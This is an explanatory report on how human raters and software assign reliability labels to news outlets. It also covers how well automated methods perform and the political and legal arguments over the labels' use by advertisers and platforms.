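# Automated reliability labels for news sources: benefits for media literacy and risks of misuse

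## What source-reliability labels are and who uses them

A source-reliability label is a rating of a whole news outlet or web domain, given as a category or a score. Journalists, volunteers and companies have published such labels for about a decade, and researchers now build software to label outlets nobody has rated.

NewsGuard, a US company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, has a browser extension that shows a site's score in a small icon beside links to it. Suppose a reader searching for news about a local election finds a story on an unfamiliar site with a score in the 40s. Hovering over the icon brings up a summary headed "Proceed with Caution", which describes the site as unreliable because it fails several basic journalistic standards. One more click opens a longer report, which NewsGuard calls a Nutrition Label, with details of who runs the site, the reasons for the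 score and any reply from the publisher. The score and report cover the site as a whole and don't assess the election story itself.

### Sources, articles and claims

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, distinguish three tasks that people often confuse. Fact-checking tests a single claim, fake-news detection examines a whole article, and source reliability estimation judges the outlet that published it. The main advantage of judging the outlet is speed. False stories spread mainly through social media, but some website has to host them first, and a person who knows that website's record can be wary of a story before any fact-checker has looked at it.

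A label summarizes an outlet's overall record, so an individual story may be true or false whatever the outlet's label. The raters' rules allow for this. NewsGuard fails a site for false content only when it judges that the amount shows a clear disregard for accuracy. The *Methodology* of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates thousands of outlets, permits a "High" factual rating for an outlet with one uncorrected failed fact check in the past five years if the rest of its record is clean.

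Reliability also differs from political bias. An opinion magazine can be strongly partisan and still check its facts carefully. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for people who study the encyclopedia's "neutral point of view" policy, Wikipedia's editors may cite such sources but should attribute the claims in the text and not give the viewpoint undue weight.

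Popularity is also a poor guide to reliability. Some earlier researchers estimated reliability from web traffic or PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. Burdisso and colleagues object that these numbers measure authority and popularity, which gossip sites and the satirical site *The Onion* have plenty of, and may not measure trustworthiness at all.

### The human raters

A rater is any person, company, community or program that assigns source-reliability labels. NewsGuard, a company that began in 2018, employs about 50 journalists as analysts and covers more than 35,000 news sources in nine countries. It estimates that these sources account for about 95% of online engagement with news in those countries. An analyst examines a site, drafts the Nutrition Label and contacts the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor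 and the two chief executives then review the result. Satire sites, and platforms that mainly host users' own posts, get a written description without a score.

The score comes from nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, in the version of April 14, 2026, gives them these weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
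| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labelling of advertising | 7.5 |
| Disclosure of who is in charge, with conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names of content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

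NewsGuard calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable. Its browser icon used to be green for scores of 60 or above and red for lower scores, but according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, the company replaced the two colours with the score itself.

Each criterion is pass or fail, with no partial credit. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise but says that finer grading is not feasible when people must rate thousands of sites. Under this system, a site that fails the criterion on false content can outscore one that publishes nothing false. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria, on false content and on responsible reporting, but passes everything else scores 60, which NewsGuard describes as "Credible with Exceptions". A site that publishes nothing false can score 50 if it fails the four disclosure criteria at the bottom of the table, mixes news with opinion and issues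 no corrections (NewsGuard normally looks for at least one published correction a year). An "unreliable" label from NewsGuard therefore means that a site falls short on a weighted list of practices, of which accuracy is the largest single part. NewsGuard itself acknowledges one weakness in the criteria, which is that professional outlets lose five points if they hide their reporters' names because the reporters are in danger.

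MBFC is a much smaller operation, which Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015. He is its primary editor, and volunteers help with the research, according to a San Diego State University teaching guide. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 10,808 sources reviewed, 9,850 of them still live, as of July 21, 2026. Each review covers at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the primary editor has the final say on ratings.

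MBFC publishes separate scores for left–right bias, factual reporting and overall credibility. The factual reporting score is based on failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%), and MBFC takes most of the fact checks from other organisations. The credibility score gives points for low bias, high traffic and age as well as for accuracy. In a country with a free press, an outlet with a "High" factual rating, a clear partisan lean, more than three million page views a month and a ten-year history earns 7 points out of 10 and counts as highly credible. A new outlet with the same factual rating and lean but little traffic earns 4 and counts as medium. MBFC's factual rating is therefore a better measure of reliability alone, although one-sidedness still affects it slightly.

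Volunteer editors rate sources for English Wikipedia. They keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have debated repeatedly, and record the consensus of those public debates. According to Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) in *What did Elon change?*, the list has only 880 domains. The categories range from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated" and "blacklisted". Editors do not apply them strictly. About one in five English Wikipedia articles cites at least one source rated "generally unreliable".

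The Wikipedia list is small, but it partly makes up for this with detail that a single score for a domain cannot express. Editors treat *Forbes* articles as generally reliable when its own staff wrote them, but not when outside contributors did, and they accept *HuffPost* on subjects other than politics. They rate the technology site CNET differently for different periods, having downgraded it after a change of owner and again after it began to publish AI-written articles.

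Ad Fontes Media, a US company, rates news sources by scoring individual articles. According to its *Methodology*, three analysts, who identify as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning respectively, read each article, score it separately for reliability and bias, and then compare and discuss their scores. The company averages the three analysts' scores for each article, then combines the article scores into a source score using a proprietary formula that gives extra weight to low-quality and highly biased articles. It has more than 30 analysts and has rated over 4,770 sources, of which about 2,950 are websites or print publications and the rest are podcasts and video programmes.

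### Why people automate the ratings

Rating sources takes a lot of labour. NewsGuard aims to review every source at least once a year, which for some 50 analysts and 35,000 sources means roughly 700 reviews per analyst per year, or nearly three every working day. Ad Fontes Media has collected more than 283,800 individual ratings for its 4,770 sources, about 60 for each.

Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) wanted labels for the 713,534 news articles in *NELA-GT-2018* so that researchers could study misinformation and train software to detect it. Experts could not check that many articles, so the researchers gave each article the ratings of its outlet. They took these ratings from eight assessment sites, including NewsGuard, MBFC and a Wikipedia list of fake news websites. However, 40 of the 194 outlets had no rating from any of the eight sites, and the researchers had already left out small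 local news sites, which would probably have had the fewest ratings.

New sites also appear faster than people can read them. Media Bias/Fact Check has documented more than 1,000 websites from politically connected, right-leaning networks, many of which imitate local newspapers but do no original reporting. Other sites move the same content to a new web address, and NewsGuard's staff have to notice the move and transfer the old rating.

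Burdisso and colleagues conclude that human rating services are neither exhaustive nor easy to keep current, and that software must supplement them. Such software learns from existing human ratings, called seed labels, or spreads them to other outlets. The team's method uses a web graph, a map of websites in which each link from one site to another is an arrow. Their graph includes 17,057 English-language news sources, while MBFC has fewer than 10,000 live sources.

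Software built on seed labels reproduces the human raters' judgments, good and bad, so the quality of a list like MBFC's affects many people who never read it. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, call that list the opinions of a single person and want academics to stop using it. The raters disagree about automation. Ad Fontes Media sells its business customers daily article ratings that combine human work with AI, but uses only human ratings for its public chart. MBFC allows AI tools only for copy-editing and bars them from choosing sources, weighing evidence or assigning scores.

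### Who uses the labels

Readers consult labels in a browser or an app before they decide whether to trust a story; NewsGuard charges them $4.95 a month.

Teachers use labels to introduce lateral reading, the habit of judging a site by leaving it and checking what others say about it. Microsoft shows NewsGuard ratings on the results page of Search Coach, its search tool for students, with a reminder that an unrated site is not necessarily bad. The University of Illinois Library's *Media Bias Fact Check* entry introduces students to the MBFC site as a way to look up an outlet's bias and factual reporting.

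Burdisso and colleagues note that fact-checkers and reporters often look up an outlet on NewsGuard or MBFC when they need to know where a piece of information came from.

Researchers use labels to assess the quality of many sources at once. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, against Wikipedia's list. They found that 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one blacklisted source, about nine times the share on Wikipedia. MBFC's ratings are even more common in research, and a 2026 citation study found references to the site in 372 scholarly papers.

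Advertisers use labels to decide where their advertisements may run, because automated campaigns place them on more websites than a marketing department can read. An average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to an industry figure in NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), a legal filing against an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Platforms and search engines license ratings to give their users context about sources. According to NewsGuard, some of the largest AI companies also use its data.

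Readers who use a browser extension can see the label, read the reasons for it, and ignore both. When an advertiser or platform uses the same label without displaying it, readers may never learn about it, and the outlet may notice only a drop in income or audience.

### Dual use and the three misuses

A tool has dual use when it serves a harmful purpose as well as its intended, beneficial one. Lists of unreliable news sites, which advertisers use to decide where their ads run, are an example. In its petition, NewsGuard says it had reported that Warren Buffett was unintentionally the largest advertiser one year on Sputnik News, a Russian government propaganda site, through the insurer Geico, in which he is an investor. An advertiser with a list of unreliable sites can stop such payments. But if the list included an honest newspaper, by mistake or by design, the advertiser would stop paying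 that newspaper too, and could not easily tell that it had been wrongly listed.

A malicious actor here means anyone who deliberately corrupts or exploits labels to mislead the public or harm an outlet. It may be a state, a company or a private group. Such an actor can misuse labels in three ways.

One misuse of reliability labels is to attack a legitimate outlet, either by getting an existing rater to mark it unreliable or by setting up a rating system to do so. A careful rater can do similar damage by mislabeling an outlet accidentally. The false flag rate measures these errors as the share of reliable outlets that a tool wrongly labels unreliable.

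Labels can also affect how often people see an outlet's work in search results, feeds, news aggregators or AI answers. Operators of these services can rank outlets by label and place some so low that few people see them, without removing any articles. Brendan Carr, now chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" that works through advertisers and technology companies. NewsGuard rejects the accusation.

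The remaining misuse is making propaganda look reliable. Part of any good score comes from formal practices that a propagandist can copy, such as naming an owner, publishing a staff page and clearly marking advertising. On NewsGuard's scale, the four disclosure criteria are together worth 25 points, more than the criterion on false content.

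## How software estimates a source's reliability

Developers start with outlets that people have already rated and look for measurable features that separate the well-rated ones from the badly rated ones. They then use those features to predict how a human rater would label an outlet nobody has reviewed. The features may come from the outlet's articles, links between websites, or what a language model learned about the outlet during training.

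Developers test the software by hiding some of the human ratings from it and counting how often it reproduces them. Most use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). An accuracy of 80% on such a test means that the software agreed with MBFC on four outlets in five, whether or not MBFC's ratings were correct.

### Classifiers trained on text and audience

In *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (2018), Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues collected 1,066 news sites and sorted them into low, mixed and high factuality using MBFC's ratings. They downloaded between 10 and 100 articles from each site, almost 95,000 in total, and measured 141 features of each article, including readability, emotional tone, and the number of Facebook shares and comments. They then averaged each feature across a site's articles to create a profile of the site.

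The researchers also used information from outside the articles: the text of the outlet's Wikipedia page, details of its Twitter account, its traffic rank and the form of its web address, since fraudulent sites often have long addresses full of digits and hyphens. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard program that looks for the boundary that best separates labelled examples. Each round used four fifths of the sites for training and the remaining fifth for testing, and the researchers repeated this until they had tested every site.

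The program gave the same label as Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) for 65.5% of sites. Calling every site "high" would have matched MBFC for 50.8%, so the gain was modest. Article text was the most useful input and reached 64.4% on its own, while traffic rank did no better than calling every site "high".

Checking only whether an outlet had a Wikipedia page gave 59.1%. This test is easy to run and fairly effective, but it partly measures prominence, so a new local newspaper with careful reporters would probably fail it.

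Classifiers of this kind also depend on data that other companies control. Alexa, the service that supplied the traffic ranks, has closed. In 2024, Burdisso and colleagues could compare their own method with these classifiers only on the old dataset, because social media platforms had restricted access to their data.

### Spreading labels through links

Burdisso and colleagues used only the links between news sites, not text or social media. They assumed that a site resembles the sites that link to it, which let them extend ratings from rated sites to unrated ones.

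The researchers built their web graph from 103 million articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering August of each year from 2019 to 2022. The graph has 17,057 sites and 909,354 connections. Each connection is weighted by the share of one site's links that go to the other. If a tenth of the links in a newspaper's articles lead to the BBC, the connection from the newspaper to the BBC has a weight of 0.1.

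Each site *s* also has a starting value, *r(s)*, which comes from the seed labels. It is +1 if human raters consider the site reliable, −1 if they consider it unreliable, and 0 if its rating is mixed or it has none. The software then calculates a score for every site:

score(*s*) = *r(s)* + γ × the sum, over all sites *t* that link to *s*, of (share of *t*'s links that go to *s*) × score(*t*)

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much of a site's score passes along its links. Every score depends on other scores, so the software starts with all of them at zero and recalculates until they stop changing. It then labels a site "reliable" if its score is above zero and "unreliable" otherwise.

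Suppose two rated sites link to an unrated site, X. Site A is reliable (+1) and sends 20% of its links to X. Site B is unreliable (−1) and sends 50% of its links to X. If γ is 0.4 and there are no other links, the score of X is:

0 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × −1) = 0.4 × −0.3 = −0.12

The software labels X unreliable, although a reliable site links to it and nobody has looked at what it publishes. Suppose half of X's links go to another unrated site, Y, which has no other incoming links. Y scores 0.4 × 0.5 × −0.12 = −0.024. The score shrinks with each step, but the label depends only on the sign, so the software labels Y unreliable too. The researchers got the best results with γ between 0.15 and 0.3, which makes distant sites count for even less than in this example.

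Under this rule, an outlet's outgoing links have no direct effect on its score. The researchers also tried scoring each site by the sites it links to, and the results were much worse. One likely reason is that any site can link to the BBC, but getting the BBC to link back is harder. Incoming links can still be manipulated, since a malicious actor can set up sites to produce them.

The researchers reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine a label's precision (the share of sites given the label that deserve it) with its recall (the share of deserving sites that receive it). The score is high only if both are high. On the largest test set, with 1,630 reliable sites and 487 unreliable or mixed ones, the rule scored 88.3 for reliable sites and 61.1 for the others.

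The rule wrongly labelled about 12% of the reliable sites "unreliable". Because reliable sites greatly outnumbered the rest, about four in ten "unreliable" labels went to sites that human raters considered reliable. The rule also missed almost 40% of the sites it should have flagged.

When the researchers removed the mixed sites, the F1 score rose to 95.8 for reliable sites but only to 62.0 for unreliable ones. The false flag rate fell to about 5%, but four in ten "unreliable" labels were still wrong because reliable sites now outnumbered unreliable ones by nearly ten to one. The average F1 score of 81 in the paper's abstract comes from this easier test and a different rule, in which sites "invest" their reliability in the sites they link to and collect a return.

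The team also compared its scores with NewsGuard's for 85 sites using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 when the software's seeds included the sites' own reliable or unreliable labels, and about 0.67 when the researchers removed those labels. The lower figure better indicates how the software would perform on unrated outlets, since they have no labels of their own. PageRank reached 0.54 without any seed labels, so part of the agreement with NewsGuard may reflect the sites' prominence.

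Coverage is another weakness. The researchers had human labels for 5,332 sites, but only 2,117 of them appeared in the graph. The graph contained two thirds of the reliable sites and only about 12% of the unreliable ones (some of the missing sites had probably closed). A new site may have no incoming links, in which case it would score exactly zero. The researchers suggest treating such a site as unknown, but their tests counted a score of zero as unreliable, so anyone who used the test rule unchanged would label every new site without incoming links unreliable.

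Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Media Landscape*, applied the same formula and graph to MBFC's ratings of factual reporting and political leaning. For factual reporting, the F1 score was 98.7 for outlets with a high rating and 71.6 for those with a low one. For politics, it was 82.4 for left-leaning outlets and 65.8 for right-leaning ones. Links between news sites therefore reflect political leaning as well as quality, and a political slant in the seed labels could spread through those links.

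Software can also connect sites through the people who share them. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) describes a network that joins two news sites if the same chat groups share both unusually often. Sites in this network tended to have neighbours of similar reliability. Burdisso and colleagues used a fixed formula, but this study used graph neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to combine information about a site with information about its neighbours. These programs consistently classified sites better than similar programs that did not use the network.

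### Combining links, text and time

*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, introduced a much larger dataset. It contains text from websites and eight monthly maps of the web, each with more than 40 million domains and at least a billion links. The researchers ran their tests on the maps for October to December 2024, around the US presidential election.

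Their best method has three steps:

1. A graph neural network converts each site's position among the links into a list of numbers.
2. A language model converts a sample of the site's text into another list.
3. The researchers average each list over the available months, join the two, and train a small neural network to predict the site's rating from the result.

They tested this in two ways. They predicted a credibility score between 0 and 1 for 11,520 news domains, using a human benchmark that combines ratings from six expert sources. They also sorted a separate set of 662,575 domains into credible and not credible. The table gives the December 2024 results for the best model of each kind.

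| Information used | Average error (news scores) | Worst single error (news scores) | Accuracy (credible or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every site) | 0.167 | 0.546 | 53.0% |
| Site's name, given to GPT-5-mini | 0.162 | 0.765 | 52.8% |
| Links | 0.128 | 0.763 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 0.506 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 | 83.6% |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 | 85.0% |

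Links and text clearly work better together than separately, and several months of data improve the result a little more. An average error of 0.107 means the predicted score was typically about a tenth of the scale from the experts' score. This may be accurate enough for researchers comparing large groups of sites.

The largest single error matters more to an individual publisher. It is 0.515, only slightly smaller than the 0.546 that results from giving every site the average score. An error that large could give an outlet that experts rate at 0.8 a score below 0.3.

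The 85% accuracy on the other test is weak evidence of how well software rates news sources. Nearly all of the 662,575 labels come from phishing datasets, which list legitimate sites and fraudulent ones that trick people into giving away passwords or card numbers. Fewer than 9,000 come from misinformation lists and Wikipedia's source ratings. A program can therefore do very well on this test by recognising scams, even if it is poor at telling an honest newspaper from a dishonest one.

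Kondrup and colleagues tested how well a model trained on one kind of label predicts the others. A model trained only on the misinformation labels was correct for 47.1% of the full test set, which is worse than giving every site the same answer. A model trained only on phishing labels was correct for 76.4%, and the same type of model trained on all the labels was correct for 77.4%. There were far fewer misinformation labels, which may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that signs of an unreliable news site are of little use for spotting a scam, and the same may well hold in reverse.

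In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) checked 2,672 domains against Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns users about malware and phishing. Nearly all the domains came from lists of fake, misleading or otherwise problematic news sites, but Google had flagged only two. The median domain was 14 years old, whereas phishing sites tend to be new.

Links also change quickly, which is a problem for methods that rely on them. Only 19% of the links in the three monthly maps appeared in every month. A links-only model that Kondrup and colleagues trained on November data was 74.3% accurate for November and 54.0% accurate for December. When they gave the model text as well, its accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 79.2%. A site's writing apparently changes more slowly than its links do, so a tool that uses links alone needs frequent retraining.

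To keep the maps manageable, the researchers removed domains with fewer than three links. Even in a dataset this large, that would exclude many new and very small outlets, which are among the sites that most need an automated label.

### Asking a language model about an outlet

Language models have so far done badly at rating an outlet's reliability from its name, though this would be a much simpler method. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked several models to rate outlets' factual reporting as low, mixed or high. The best model, Llama 3 70B, agreed with MBFC 56.5% of the time, slightly less than the 57.1% it would have scored by answering "high" for every outlet.

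A newer model, GPT-5-mini, was barely better than a constant guess at predicting the expert scores in the CrediBench test. In one set of 1,722 queries, it gave no rating for about 19% of the outlets, usually because it had too little information about them. With web search on, that share dropped to about 6%, but the model's average error fell only from 0.162 to 0.158.

Yang and Menczer (2025) audited nine language models' ratings of news sources. Summarising that audit, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) report in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* that the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with human experts' ratings, and that the models tended to favour left-leaning sites. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their rating is correct, since they may share the same mistakes.

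Mujahid and colleagues got better results by asking many narrow questions. They put 18 questions about each outlet to GPT-3.5, each in a separate session so that one answer could not influence the next. Seven were about whether the outlet supported a particular public figure or country, five about its position on subjects such as climate change and gun control, and six about its credibility. They then converted the answers into word counts, with extra weight for distinctive words, and trained a support vector machine to predict MBFC's rating from these counts.

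This method was 80.6% accurate. It was best at recognising outlets with a high rating, but it rated about 9% of those as mixed or low. It identified only about two thirds of the outlets with mixed or low ratings.

The researchers used professional fact-checkers' criteria only to predict political bias, although the paper's full title refers to "the Fact-Checking Methodology of Human Experts". They gave GPT-3.5 MBFC's definitions of left-wing and right-wing positions in 16 policy areas, such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and asked where each outlet stood. The best model they trained on the answers sorted outlets into left, centre and right with 93.5% accuracy. For factual reporting, they wrote their own questions and left the use of professional criteria to future work, so the 80.6% figure is not evidence that GPT-3.5 can follow a fact-checker's method.

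GPT-3.5 also answered these questions without reading any of the outlet's articles, relying on what it had learned in training. Mujahid and colleagues found that it was less accurate for outlets with less web traffic and for outlets outside the US. They show both patterns in charts without giving exact rates. The most likely explanation is that the training data contained more about large American outlets. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the ratings it was supposed to predict, since MBFC's reviews are public web pages.

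This is a problem for a tool meant to cover outlets that people have not rated. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and current models contain information about many more outlets. But no model's training data can cover a site that opened after the training ended.

### Judging an outlet by its articles

Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to solve this problem in July 2026 by having a language model read the articles without telling it which outlet had published them. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, with equal numbers that MBFC rates as having low, medium and high credibility. For each article, the model Llama 3.3 70B carried out four checks:

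- whether the content agreed with evidence from a Google search
- whether the text used any of 18 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language or false choices
- whether the headline matched the article
- whether the text was politically biased

The researchers gave recent articles more weight because an outlet can improve or decline. They measured an article's age in years back from the outlet's newest article, and set its weight to 1 divided by one more than its age. An article from the same year as the newest one has a weight of 1, one from the year before has 1/2, and one from nine years before has 1/10. For each check, the software adds up the weights of the articles in each category and converts the totals into shares. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests on these shares, then rates the outlet low, medium or high.

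The tree agreed with MBFC on 88.4% of outlets, or 83.4% without the weighting for time. GPT-5.5, which received the outlet's name and up to five articles, agreed on only 58.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because the researchers trained it on MBFC's ratings and gave GPT-5.5 no examples of them. Some of the gap is probably because the tree learned where MBFC sets the cutoffs between its ratings.

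A more demanding test used 60 outlets whose articles in the dataset had all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. Thirty of these outlets were themselves new. The method rated 55 of the 60 correctly (92%), while GPT-5.5 got about 56% right from its own knowledge. The researchers also adapted Mujahid and colleagues' method to their dataset for a related task, predicting MBFC's factual ratings, and found that most of its errors involved the 30 new outlets. The sample is small, but the result is the best evidence so far that software can assess an outlet with no reputation.

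The final ratings depended mostly on what the articles said. The share of factual articles accounted for 57% of the tree's decisions, and the share free of propaganda accounted for another 29%. The design of the web pages had no influence on the ratings.

The method needs enough articles from each outlet. In the most closely examined part of the data, it misclassified 11 of 91 outlets, all of which had fewer than eight articles in the dataset. It rated Fox News highly credible on the basis of a single neutral and accurate article, while Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gave the outlet a low rating.

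The time weighting can make small samples even less dependable. The site act.tv had one article from 2025, with a weight of 1, and four from 2016, with a weight of 0.1 each, so the newest article made up 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of the total. Llama misclassified that article as factual instead of mixed, which raised the site's rating from medium to high. The researchers recommend using more than eight recent articles. They also acknowledge that checking against Google makes results hard to reproduce, since the search results may change from day to day.

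### A simple weighted score

A plain weighted formula is easier to inspect than any of these systems. Loth and colleagues used one to score the 2,672 domains in CRED-1, which combines OpenSources, a list that the media scholar Melissa Zimdars began in 2016, with the Iffy.news index of sites with poor factual ratings from MBFC. The compact version is 145 kilobytes, so a browser extension can store the whole list on the user's device and check sites without sending their addresses to a company. Almost all the listed sites have known problems, and Loth and colleagues warn that a site's absence does not show that it is reliable.

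Half of a domain's score comes from its category. A "fake" site gets 0 for this part, an "unreliable" one 0.2, a "mixed" one 0.5 and a "reliable" one 1. Iffy.news's credibility score and the number of claims that fact-checkers have examined each have a weight of 15%. The domain's popularity and age have 5% each. These weights add up to 90%, so a site with complete data could not score above 0.9. If some data are missing, their weight goes to the category score.

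The printed formula for the fact-checking part, 1 − log₁₀(number of claims) ÷ 1.7 with a minimum of 0, appears to contain a mistake. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a site with one fact-checked claim should get a value of 1, but the text gives 0.82. Adding 1 to the number of claims before taking the logarithm would produce 0.82, so the printed formula may lack that step. The difference changes a site's final score by less than 0.03, and only 67 of the 2,672 domains have any fact-checked claims.

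Oddly, under the formula's published rules, a "fake" site looks more credible after its first fact-check. If nobody has fact-checked the site, its fact-checking data count as missing, and the formula uses the "fake" category's value of 0 for that part of the score. Once fact-checkers examine one of the site's claims, that value rises to 0.82 and the overall score rises by about 0.12.

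## Four views of automated labelling

Most public argument about source-reliability labels concerns human raters, especially NewsGuard, rather than the software that copies them. But objections to a rater also apply to a program trained on that rater's labels, and the program raises a new objection because it labels outlets that nobody has examined. People who argue about labels hold four main views. Each rests on a few premises, and opponents usually dispute only one or two of them.

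### Labels as a public aid

NewsGuard describes its mission as giving internet users the context they need to decide whether to rely on a news source. Its argument, with an addition from researchers who build open datasets, runs as follows:

1. Readers and advertisers come across far more sources than they can check.
2. Without help, they leave the choice to someone else, such as a government, a technology company with a secret algorithm or a partisan advocacy group.
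3. Trained journalists can rate a site by published, apolitical criteria, explain the score and print the publisher's comments. Readers can then see both sides and decide for themselves.
4. Human raters cannot reach every site, but software can extend their work to the sites they miss.

The conclusion is that labels, including automated ones, leave people better informed and take no decision away from them.

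NewsGuard argues for the first three premises, and the fourth comes from researchers such as Burdisso and colleagues. Schlichtkrull (2024) also defends the fourth premise in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*. He built an open dataset from MBFC's reports, which he calls extensive but far from complete. He wants to supplement human-written reports where they are missing or thin, not replace them.

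Opponents mainly reject the claim that the criteria are apolitical. Conservative critics say that NewsGuard marks down right-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replies that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than the *Daily Kos*. These examples refute the charge that left-leaning outlets always score higher, but three pairs that the company chose can't show how it treats the two sides overall. NewsGuard adds that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased, but this legal argument doesn't address their accuracy.

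There is also a gap between the third premise and the fourth. A reader who doubts a NewsGuard score can read the reasons for it, but a program that calculates a score from links gives no reasons. Automation can therefore bring back the unexplained algorithm that NewsGuard set out to replace. Schlichtkrull's software partly avoids this problem because it writes a short description of the outlet instead of a score.

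### Labels as power over speech

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. He is the most powerful critic of the way advertisers use ratings. He made his case as a commissioner in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), and again as chairman in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which concerned a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG. Together the two statements give this argument:

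1. Most publishers, including thousands of small independent ones, could not survive without advertising.
2. Advertisers often lack the expertise to choose where their ads should run, so they hire agencies to decide. The merger would leave only five significant competitors in that business.
3. NewsGuard licenses lists of sites to include or exclude, so a poor rating can "choke off the advertising dollars" that a site lives on.
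4. The ratings are slanted. NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to deceptive and biased coverage by major left-leaning outlets.
5. When competing companies agree to shun a publisher, they are running a group boycott, which antitrust law forbids.

A few raters, and the agencies that act on their lists, can deprive a lawful outlet of income even though no court has ruled against it and its readers still want it.

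Ferguson limits this argument to companies that coordinate where they advertise, and to the ready-made exclusion lists that make coordination easy. He wrote in 2024 that NewsGuard is "free to rate websites by whatever metric it wants", and added in 2025 that advertisers may still choose where their ads appear. He repeated the distinction in 2026, when NewsGuard asked the FTC to drop its demand for documents. According to his *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, the FTC wants to know whether advertisers and ad agencies unlawfully agreed to use certain lists. The FTC has since filed a complaint alleging that three large ad agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, colluded on common "brand safety" standards aimed at misinformation.

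The Media Research Center, a conservative organisation that monitors the press, makes a broader accusation. *FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson Puts NewsGuard on Notice*, an article on its website NewsBusters, groups NewsGuard with "leftist media sentinels" that encourage boycotts of right-leaning outlets. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, extends the complaint from advertising to news aggregators. The Center's researchers compared the outlets in Apple's and Google's daily top 20 stories with those that Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard rate as highly reliable, and Moon presents the overlap as evidence of an "anti-conservative agenda". The overlap alone does not show that Apple or Google used the ratings, since an aggregator might favour large, established outlets for other reasons.

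Some on the left object to NewsGuard too. Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued it for defamation and also named the United States as a defendant. According to NewsGuard, a federal court in New York dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the site cannot bring the same claims again. The argument about power applies equally to left-wing and right-wing outlets. If raters marked down outlets far from mainstream opinion in either direction, the fourth premise would change but the conclusion would still follow.

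Opponents argue that advertisers buy ratings as information and use them as they like, rather than being passive clients. Public Knowledge (2025), a US advocacy group, cites the standard contract published by the advertising industry's main trade association, under which advertisers themselves specify in writing which settings are safe for their brands. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) adds that NewsGuard's whole business is expressing opinions about news sources, which the First Amendment protects. NewsGuard makes the same argument in its dispute with the FTC, which reached a federal appeals court in October 2026 (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

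Ferguson accepts that antitrust law generally allows competitors to behave alike if each decides alone. If twenty advertisers separately buy the same list and drop the same newspaper, they have probably broken no antitrust law, even though the newspaper loses as much money as it would if they had conspired. That loss could be most of its income. Ferguson's legal case, which depends largely on collusion, therefore covers only part of the worry about concentrated power.

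### Labels as political judgments

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues would object to MBFC's ratings even if no advertiser had ever used them. They deny that the ratings measure what they appear to measure:

1. Political groups compete to define words such as "liberal" and "biased", so no definition is neutral.
2. A rater has to choose a definition anyway, and is likely to choose one that seems like common sense.
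3. Common sense about politics is partly the product of successful political campaigns.
4. Once a rating is a number in a table, people stop noticing the choices behind it. Researchers treat it as a measurement, and developers treat it as the correct answer for software to learn.

They conclude that MBFC turns contested political judgments into apparent facts, and that researchers then give those facts scientific authority.

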